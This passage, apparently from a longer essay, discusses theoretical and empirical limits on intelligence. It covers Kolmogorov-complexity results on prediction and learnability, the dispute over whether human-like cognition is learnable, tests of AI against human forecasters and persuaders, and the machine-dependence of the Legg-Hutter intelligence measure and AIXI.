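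*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a theorem by Antunes and Fortnow that makes this more precise. The theorem uses the gap in length between the shortest program that produces an input and the shortest program that produces it quickly. Under an unproved assumption about replacing random choices with deterministic ones, a problem is easy on average for all samplable distributions if and only if some algorithm solves it in time at most exponential in this gap, apart from a polynomial factor, on every input. So the algorithm can be slow only on inputs that have a short description but take a long time to produce from it. Later researchers proved a version without the assumption.

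### Predictors and simple sequences

Simplicity can also preserve a limit on learning. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a simple program could learn to predict every sequence of bits that a computer can generate. The predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next bit. It has learned the sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

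Every predictor still fails on some sequence, which anyone can construct by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. A predictor that always guesses "0" fails on 1111…, and one that starts with "0" and then repeats the last bit it saw fails on 101010…. Guessing at random does not help much, because the sequence can always continue with the bit that the predictor is less likely to guess.

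A program for the contrary sequence needs only the predictor's program and a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn all sequences with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also showed that predictors only slightly more complex than this can learn all of these sequences.

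The result limits simple predictors only in the worst case. Each of them fails on some simple sequence, but no sequence makes them all fail, because one predictor can run the program that generates it. A simple predictor can also learn some very complex sequences. For example, "always guess 0" learns any sequence that begins with a million random bits and then continues with zeros forever. The theorem restricts complicated predictors much less, and a neural network whose weights fill a gigabyte could have a complexity of about eight billion bits.

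Restricting the class to sequences with short programs therefore does not remove the limit, but restricting it to sequences that are quick to compute does. Legg describes a single simple predictor that learns every sequence whose first n bits can be generated in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, discards those that disagree with the bits seen, and uses the first remaining program in a fixed order to predict the next bit. The contrary sequence for this predictor still exists, but it takes too long to compute to belong to the class.

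The predictor is impractical because after 100 bits it has about 2¹⁰¹ programs to run, for up to 2¹⁰¹ steps each. Legg considers the problem trivial when only the sequences have a time limit, and suggests restricting the predictors as well. But for any fast predictor, there is still a sequence it never learns. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess, which takes hardly longer than running the predictor alone. Whether a simple predictor can learn everything in the class thus depends on how much more computing power it has than whatever generates the sequences.

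### The dispute over learning human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition is intrinsically computationally intractable". If the proof is right, no practical method of learning from data can be relied on to produce such a system.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the formal problem before disputing the conclusion. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviours. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, that satisfies

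$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

Here s is a situation drawn from D, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those appropriate in s. If 5 of 100 behaviours are appropriate, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time. The program has to beat random guessing by a margin ε(n) that may shrink as situations get longer, though not too fast. She also only needs to succeed with non-negligible probability. These are modest demands, so a proof that she can't meet them would be a strong result.

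The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara had shown to be intractable under standard assumptions. The solver can draw examples labeled yes or no from a distribution, and must decide which of two guaranteed possibilities holds: either some short, efficient program labels them all correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. If Ingenia had a learning method that always worked, she could apply it to these examples and check whether the resulting program beats chance. This would solve an intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that there is no such method.

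Guerzhoy objects that D changes meaning. In the informal account it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof works if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every samplable distribution, but then it shows only that some efficiently computable functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

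Guerzhoy also applies the argument to image classification. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same steps would "prove" that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, but neural networks have done so successfully since 2012. The same steps would even rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. One could make a similar reply about human behaviour itself, because language models predict human writing far better than chance, although success on texts of limited length can't refute a claim about how difficulty grows.

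Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because Ingenia has better conditions than any real engineer. Guerzhoy answers that they make her task easier in some ways but may also make it harder, because she must handle distributions that people might never produce. He compares this to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its type are NP-complete, when that puzzle might belong to an easy special case.

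One possible defence of the proof is that it does restrict D, by requiring an efficient sampler. According to Guerzhoy, the paper and van Rooij's public comments both imply that this restriction matters. Goldreich defended it as wide enough to contain every natural distribution, but a class chosen to leave nothing out will also contain many unnatural ones. For example, an efficient program can pair each situation with the output of a cryptographic hash function, which looks unrelated to the input, and nobody has shown that people behave like this.

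Neerlandistiek (2024), an online magazine for Dutch studies, reported a talk that van Rooij gave before Guerzhoy's reply. The talk presented a more guarded version of the theorem, in which learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Guerzhoy's point about inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at some problems than others, concerns such assumptions. Convolutional networks suit natural images, and some other design might suit human behaviour, though Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find it. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim of intractability in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), citing the 2024 proof.

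Guerzhoy thinks a valid proof that human behaviour can't be learned would need a mathematical description of that behaviour, or at least of some part of it that is hard to learn, though he does not claim to show that it is learnable. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so perhaps some of their behaviour is as hard to predict as the output of an arbitrary program. A person can also encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no system without the key could predict the result. Guerzhoy does not consider this a natural or interesting problem, and he asks anyone who repairs the proof by describing an unlearnable part of behaviour to show that this part is worth learning. Predicting the encrypted message would fail that test as a measure of human-like intelligence, since other people can't do it either.

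## The claim that humans are near the ceiling on real-world tasks

Computers play chess far better than people, but some writers expect machines to gain little advantage over people at most "real-world" tasks outside games. The best-known version of this claim is in *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* names forecasting and persuasion as two tasks on which people should keep up with machines, and researchers have since run tests on both.

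### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the computer's lead in chess to speed. They consider speed irrelevant in most areas because few tasks need fast reactions or long calculations done quickly. When a task does need speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people automate the fast part with a narrow tool and stay in charge of the rest. They therefore think there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" on which AI can "blow past human performance". In many other areas, they expect the irreducible error to be high and human performance to be "essentially near that limit".

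Their two concrete predictions are narrower. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit the predictions are not yet precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human limitations. For example, forecasters may be poorly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities don't match how often events happen, and persuaders may run out of patience.

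The claim limits how far machines can outperform people, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect machines' capabilities to keep increasing. It says that some error is unavoidable and that people have already eliminated most of the avoidable error. Both parts are true of guessing fair coin flips. For predicting elections, the first part is hard to doubt, but the second needs evidence.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divided the limits on human ability into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing), and knowledge limits (as in medical research). *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* similarly argues that more computing power always helps in chess, because the rules are simple and there is no hidden information, whereas inventing a technology or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge as on computing power.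 However, missing knowledge is a weaker limit than irreducible error, because experiments and better data can supply it.

The result also depends on what tools the humans can use. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". People can hardly lose that comparison, since anyone with a chess program can play the program's moves, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human chess player can do little better than that. Their prediction about forecasting could be proved wrong, because it allows people only simple tools.

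### Irreducible error in a forecast

The *Brier score* measures a probability forecast by its squared error. If a forecaster gives an event probability q, the score is (1 − q)² when the event happens and q² when it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that events of some kind happen 70% of the time and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, which averages 0.21. One who says 0.6 averages 0.22. In general, if the true probability is p,

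$$\text{expected Brier score} = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error that the forecaster adds by getting the probability wrong. The forecaster who says 0.6 is only 0.01 above the best possible score, so there seems to be almost no room for improvement.

Suppose another fact, such as the result of a private poll, splits these events evenly into some with a probability of 0.9 and others with a probability of 0.5. The lowest expected scores for the two groups are 0.09 and 0.25, so the overall floor falls to their average, 0.17. Learning this fact improves a perfect forecast by 0.04, four times as much as correcting 0.6 to 0.7 did. The floor thus depends on the information a system can obtain and use. People might be close to the floor for what they know but far above the floor for what a machine could find out.

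In response to the essay, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that life on the African savanna did not select people for the lowest possible Brier score, so he saw no reason to think that they had reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they had never tied human ability to biology, since people owe their present abilities to training, data and tools. They added that irreducible error is not "a specific number that is fixed for all time", because better polling, for example, leads to better forecasts. They argued that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit from huge amounts of computation, so trained teams with fairly simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data.

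This makes the claim clearer but leaves open which data count as available. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system answered one question by reading Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board. For another, the system followed Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travels. Human forecasters could have read the same documents, but few would do so for one question among many. The author estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take the author a week. A fast system can therefore gather more information, which lowers the floor, and so can have a large advantage in forecasting even if its final calculation is simple.

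### How much room there is above the best forecasters

Daniel Reeves thinks that human forecasters may be near the limit of possible accuracy. In 2010 he and his co-authors found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models for sports results and 6% more accurate for film takings. Nearly all of the remaining error may have been unavoidable.

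In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander (2026) answers that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, for example by capping salaries so that teams are evenly matched. The markets' Brier score for sports was about 0.21, only 0.04 better than saying 50% every time. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters scored about 0.12, which beat the same baseline by 0.13. An estimate of the floor for one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to the floor for the other.

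Alexander thinks it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters rather than level off near them. He estimates the possible gain from three analogies, one of which is how far chess programs have pulled ahead of grandmasters. For events that happen after the market put their probability at 50%, the best possible AI's forecast would have been between 54% and 62% on average, depending on the analogy. If its forecasts are well calibrated, its Brier score on all questions where the market is at 50% would be between 0.23 and 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25.

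Although the analogies are loose and Alexander says some of the numbers behind them are guesses, they help clarify what "meaningfully outperform" means. Someone deciding how much flood insurance to buy would welcome an improvement from 0.25 to 0.19, though the better forecaster would still often be wrong. In chess, a much smaller advantage on each move can add up to a win in nearly every game.

### The forecasting tests

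Until recently, people beat AI systems at forecasting. *AI Forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests between Metaculus's professional forecasters and AI systems, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The professionals won each one by 8.9 to 20 points on the platform's scale, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a tie in three of the four. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still rated its professionals ahead of AI but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

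The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In the March 2026 standings, on questions drawn from prediction platforms rather than datasets, the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.039, better than the best AI system's 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. (Scores this low suggest that many of the questions had a likely answer, since a forecaster who always says 4% for events that happen 4% of the time scores 0.038.) The gap had probably closed by July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

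In September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. AI systems also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best systems combine language models from several companies, which research different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Developers can have a system predict a past event using only data from before it, then change the system's instructions and run it again. People can't practise like this because they can't forget how the event turned out. Narayanan and Kapoor overlook this advantage in their comparison with chess, though it is a little like a chess program's ability to improve by playing against itself.

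Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the outcome, disputes the July result. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that some of the platform questions are unlike those its clients ask. One example is whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database can settle. A tie on a set that includes football and the weather is also only indirect evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about geopolitical events.

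Another weakness, which Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*, is that the platform questions show forecasters the current market price. By August 11, 2026, none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested had beaten that price by more than luck could explain, given the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and one AI system came closest. A system that copied the price would therefore do about as well as the best of them, so the platform questions are a poor test of independent judgement.

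Developers of AI forecasters also report large trading profits. A co-founder of Preseen turned $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Luck alone is unlikely to explain such a return, although the press would probably not have reported on traders who lost their money. But a trader can profit without being the better forecaster on most questions, by reacting to news faster than others or betting only where the price is obviously wrong.

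*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, "now-falsified" is premature. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, and we would expect a tie if both were near the floor. The Metaculus Cup did not pit AI against a trained human team with simple tools, and finishing first does not by itself show a large lead. But AI scores were still rising quickly when they drew level with people's, so the tie is weak evidence either way. If AI scores level off just above those of the best people over the next few years, that will be good evidence that humans are near the ceiling.

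The tie also covers only ordinary questions. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers he spoke to thought AI had improved but was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions. Conditional questions matter more to anyone choosing between policies, and giving them more weight would put people ahead again.

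### The persuasion tests

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compares AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader, assigned at random. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the shift in agreement relative to the control group, in percentage points.

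| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead uses the AI's average shift in the coaching study, and the others use its average across all the studies of political attitudes.)

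The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching study, the researchers gave 43 of them a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have said at any point. The debaters then made more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was too small to distinguish from chance. In the first two studies, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

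Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. The human persuaders were therefore well below any limit on how many opponents a 15-minute conversation can win over.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the AI had to write replies of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them, the coached debaters matched its persuasiveness. These limits also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims.

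The view that skilled people are near the limit has some support if both sides have to write short messages at human speed. Without that restriction, the limit is at least four points higher. Narayanan and Kapoor said that speed hardly matters outside a few areas, but it mattered a great deal in these conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text conversations between strangers, and speed may matter less in speech or between friends. They also disabled pasting, which may have slowed the human persuaders.

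The size of the lead also depends on when the researchers measure it. Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their views again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI's lead had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Which lead matters more depends on whether a campaign needs votes next week or wants to change public opinion for good.

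None of this directly tests the prediction about self-interest, because people usually give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The last experiment comes closer, because participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Relative to the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About 4.5 months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

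Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of test in their essay. They discussed an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, and pointed out that people often donate voluntarily, so persuading them to do so does not show that an AI could talk them into something dangerous. The objection applies even more strongly to a bonus of £1. And since they made it before these experiments, it can't be an excuse for the result. (Whether someone may redraw a task class after a failed test is a harder question, for a later section.)

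Their narrow prediction therefore has not been refuted, but partly because it is so hard to test. Researchers can't ethically persuade people to make choices that would seriously harm them, so the evidence will probably have to come from outside the laboratory, for example from comparing how much money people lose to AI-run and human-run scams. The evidence counts against the broader suggestion that people are close to the ceiling in persuasion, at least in the only setting where researchers have tested it thoroughly.

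### Can humans understand anything, given time?

The *universality hypothesis* says that humans can understand anything that any mind could understand, given enough time and suitable tools. The physicist David Deutsch defends it in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers". In his view, another kind of mind could outdo people only in speed and memory, and people can make up for both with computers. Lee Corbin and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued about the idea in 2002. People still discuss it on internet forums.

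Part of the claim's appeal comes from the theory of computation. With enough paper, a person can carry out any program by hand, so no computer can calculate anything that a patient person could not. But the same is true of a home computer from 1980 with enough storage, and nobody thinks that machine is close to the limits of intelligence. A person can also carry out the steps without understanding them. For example, someone who worked through a translation program by hand could translate Chinese into Finnish without knowing either language.

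Deutsch would reply that people can also create explanations, which a home computer can't do unless somebody writes a program for it. This distinction is fair, but the hypothesis then no longer follows from the theory of computation. Its defenders have to argue separately that other ways of creating explanations can be better than the human one only by being faster or having more memory.

Even if they are right, the qualification "given time" matters a lot. The debaters could have written a 294-word reply, but at their pace it would have taken nearly nine minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues' software ended any conversation in which one side was inactive for four minutes. If a forecasting system does a 40-hour week of research in half an hour, it works 80 times as fast as a person and can do a 40-year career's worth in six months. A person could eventually do all of this research, but not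 before the election.

Memory has a similar effect. A researcher can write down a thousand facts, but still has to think of two together to notice a connection between them. Considering all 499,500 pairs for ten seconds each would take about 58 days without sleep, and considering every group of three would take more than 50 years. Experts skip most combinations because they have a sense of which ones are promising, but they can then miss unexpected connections.

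Whether limits of speed and memory amount to a limit in kind depends on the task. On a mathematical problem with no deadline, a slower mind may only need more time, and one person can continue where another stopped. If the task has a deadline or an opponent, a slower mind can fail. The universality hypothesis leaves out deadlines and opponents, so it is compatible with every result in the forecasting and persuasion tests. It is also compatible with machines being far ahead of people at most paid work.

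### Evidence from human expertise

Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), used research on human experts to ask how far it is possible to outperform them. He describes expertise as mainly a combination of recognising patterns learned from past cases and mentally simulating what will happen next. A fire commander, for example, recognises the kind of fire and then imagines how a plan for fighting it would turn out. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations rarely had more than about three moving parts or six steps.

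A machine could learn from far more cases than one person sees in a career, and keep track of more parts at once. Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence, though he accepts that prediction has limits. On his account, people might fall short of the floor even with all the relevant data in front of them, because they can't hold enough of it in mind. The AI forecasters' ability to base nearly every part of a forecast on detailed research is the kind of advantage he describes.

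Longer simulations help only up to a point, however, because errors build up. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a simulation of six steps is entirely right about 53% of the time, and one of twelve steps only 28%. To be as reliable over twelve steps as over six, the simulator has to be right about 95% of the time at each step, which halves the error rate. More memory can do this if the errors come from ignoring relevant facts, but not if the simulator would need facts that nobody has, such as what a head of state will decide tomorrow.

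## Weighting tasks by simplicity

Researchers test forecasting and persuasion because people care about them, but Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that does not depend on what people care about. Their measure gives simpler environments more weight, so they needed an exact definition of "simpler", which they took from algorithmic information theory.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

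In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits (the length of the shortest program that produces it) is

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here x is the string, p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and U is the *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs the programs. A computer is universal if it can imitate every other computer.

Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

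No program can calculate K for every string. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those may run for a very long time without any sign of whether they will stop. Researchers can find upper bounds on K, but usually not its exact value.

Legg and Hutter weight environments using the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. An environment μ gets a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about 0.001, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about 0.000001.

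There are infinitely many environments, so the weights must be chosen to have a finite total. Legg and Hutter use machines on which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most one. For example, if "1" is a complete program, every other program has to begin with "0".

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

The measure itself is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

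The agent is π, and E is the set of all computable environments in which total reward can't exceed 1. V is the total reward π can expect in environment μ. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the usual weighted average of its scores, extended to infinitely many tasks.

Deep Blue gets a very low score. It earns a high reward at chess, but the rules of chess take many bits to describe, so chess has little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that records which action has been best rewarded after each observation scores higher, because it gets a little reward in many environments. A program that also records its own previous action scores higher still. It can do well in an environment that gives reward only when the agent switches between "up" and "down", which the simpler program can't learn to do.

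AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, weights each by the universal prior, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to compute K, which no program can do. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but they suspect that the human brain is quite specialised for its own senses and might not do much better than some learning algorithms.

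Legg and Hutter describe the measure as unbiased. The mix of questions in an IQ test reflects its makers' culture and values, but every general model of computation proposed so far has the same power, so Legg and Hutter regard computation as a basic property rather than a product of culture. Their measure includes every computable environment and gives no extra weight to language or vision just because humans are good at them.

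### Why simple tasks should count for more

Legg and Hutter chose to favour simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks how 2, 4, 6, 8 continues, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58, but a person who answered 58 would be marked wrong. Legg and Hutter think a test of intelligence should reward the use of Occam's razor on average, which it will if it gives simple environments more weight.

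How simple a task is differs from how easy it is. Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. It has a low weight because it is complex, even though every agent does perfectly in it.

Bill Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), questions the use of Occam's razor to weight tasks. In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, programs are possible answers and shorter ones are better, but in an intelligence test the programs are questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they should count for more.

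In an extended version of the same paper, Hibbard (2008) gives two replies to his own objection, but neither is decisive. The first is that if the total weight is finite, the weights have to approach zero as environments get more complex. However, they could rise until programs reach a thousand bits and only then begin to fall. The second is that shorter programs are more probable, for instance if coin flips generate the programs. This assumes that tasks come from something like coin flips, which needs evidence.

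Hibbard also considers limiting the tasks to finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of possible states. By one physicist's estimate, the universe contains at most about 10⁹⁰ bits of information, so in principle it is such a machine. There are only finitely many of these machines of a given size, so a measure can weight them all equally. But Hibbard proves that every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1.

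The proof assumes that an environment never returns to an earlier state, which Hibbard defends by appealing to the second law of thermodynamics. For any environment that gives a reward of 1 when the agent performs a certain action in a certain state, the class contains another that is identical except that it gives 0 at that point. The agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state, and it never returns there, so it can't benefit from the difference. Every reward of 1 therefore has a matching reward of 0. This is another no free lunch theorem, and it means that the weights have to be uneven even if the class is limited to environments that could physically exist.

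Lattimore and Hutter asked whether the universal prior is uneven in a useful way. Their proof uses a learner that is given the labels of all but a fixed number of inputs. If all the given labels are "1", it predicts "1" for the rest. Otherwise it uses "always 0" or "always 1", whichever has the lower expected loss on the remaining labellings. The expected losses of these two rules add up to one, so the lower is at most one half.

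The advantage comes from the labelling of all ones. Its description is short however many inputs there are, so its weight never falls below some fixed level. The other labellings that match it on every input seen so far need descriptions that specify where the zeros are, and their weight shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

Suppose the all-ones labelling has a weight of 0.01 and these others have a combined weight of 0.001. The learner does at least as well as chance on the remaining weight of 0.989, so its expected loss is at most 0.4945 + 0.001 = 0.4955. The universal prior therefore provides a free lunch, but in this example it guarantees an improvement of less than half a percentage point. Lattimore and Hutter call their proposition "extremely weak".

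Lattimore and Hutter then study a learner that chooses the simplest labelling consistent with the labels it has seen. It does much better on simple problems if it gets good examples. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings from 0000 to 1111 and each one's label is its first bit. If the learner sees only the first eight labels, which are all zeros, the simplest consistent labelling is probably "all zeros", which is wrong for the other eight inputs. With randomly chosen examples, the learner would probably find the right rule. They add that such a small example isn't strictly reliable, because the simplest labelling of 16 inputs can depend heavily on the reference machine. They expect this problem to disappear for natural machines once there are more than about 1,000 inputs.

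### Changing the reference machine

The usual reason for not worrying about the machine is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

To see why, take the shortest program for x on U. Since V is universal, it can run an interpreter for U's programs, so the interpreter followed by the original program produces x on V. The interpreter adds the same number of bits whatever x is. The same argument works with U and V swapped. According to *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026), this is why people commonly omit the machine and speak of *the* Kolmogorov complexity of a string.

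For prediction, the theorem means that the choice of machine matters little over a long sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that a predictor using the universal prior makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate, and that changing the machine changes this limit only by a constant. If that constant is a hundred mistakes, it hardly matters over a billion predictions.

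In Legg and Hutter's measure, the constant is in the exponent, so a difference of ten bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 1,024. This effect is permanent because the measure has no long run in which it could fade.

Even a three-bit difference in complexity can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a maze has a complexity of 3 bits and a card game 6 bits on U, while on V the maze has 6 bits and the card game 3. System A gets the full reward in the maze and nothing in the card game, and system B does the opposite. If they tie everywhere else, A scores eight times as much as B across these two environments on U, and B scores eight times as much as A on V.

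*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates the effect on a predictor trained on tasks from one machine's prior and tested on tasks from another's. Once each prior's weights are scaled to sum to one, a task's weight can differ between the two priors by a factor of up to 4ᶜ. The guarantee on the predictor's average performance has the same form, but its constants can be large. If c is 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, 4ᶜ is more than 10⁶⁰.

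### Hibbard's machine

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. Two years later, Hibbard showed how extreme the effect can be. For any environment μ and any margin ε, however small, he constructs a universal machine on which every agent's score satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V^{\pi}_{\mu} \;\le\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}V^{\pi}_{\mu} + \varepsilon$$

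So the agent's score is half its reward in the chosen environment, plus less than ε for its performance in all other environments. For ε = 0.01, the machine treats programs as follows.

| Program | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the chosen environment |
| One to seven zeros, then a 1 | Never halts |
| Eight zeros, then any ordinary program | Runs the ordinary program as usual |

The chosen environment has a one-bit program, so its weight is ½. Every other environment's program begins with eight zeros, so their combined weight is at most 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004. The machine is still universal, because it can run any program after those zeros.

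A system that is perfect in the chosen environment and useless everywhere else scores at least 0.5, while a system that is useless there and perfect everywhere else scores less than 0.01. If the chosen environment is chess against an opponent that Deep Blue always beats, Deep Blue ranks among the most intelligent agents possible, far above a system that could do everything except play chess.

The construction can also limit the intelligence scores that agents can get. If the chosen environment never gives any reward, no agent, including AIXI, can score more than about 0.004. If it always gives the full reward, every agent scores at least 0.5, even one that does nothing. We therefore can't infer anything about intelligence from the highest or lowest possible score on this scale until someone has justified the choice of machine.

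Hibbard also points out that, whichever machine is chosen, the total weight is finite, so a finite list of environments determines all but a tiny part of every agent's score. The measure covers as wide a range of environments as Legg and Hutter promised, but nearly all of them hardly affect the score. Lucky early choices in a few heavily weighted environments may give a less intelligent agent a lead that a more intelligent one can't make up in the harder environments.

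### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter obtained similar results for AIXI. They called these results "entirely negative", although Hutter had defined AIXI and helped devise the measure.

AIXI gets the highest score only if it uses the same machine as the measure. To give it a terrible score, Leike and Hutter define an environment that never gives any reward if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and always gives full reward if it starts with any other. They give this environment a weight of, say, 0.99 and divide the remaining 0.01 among all environments according to an ordinary universal prior. The result is also a universal prior. Under this new prior, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

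AIXI's own behaviour depends on the machine, so requiring AIXI and the measure to use the same machine doesn't solve the problem. Leike and Hutter show this with the *dogmatic prior*. It can be built for any *policy* (a rule that picks an action after every possible history, such as "always do nothing") that a computer can follow. They define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal prior while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever ("hell") once the agent departs from it. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2.

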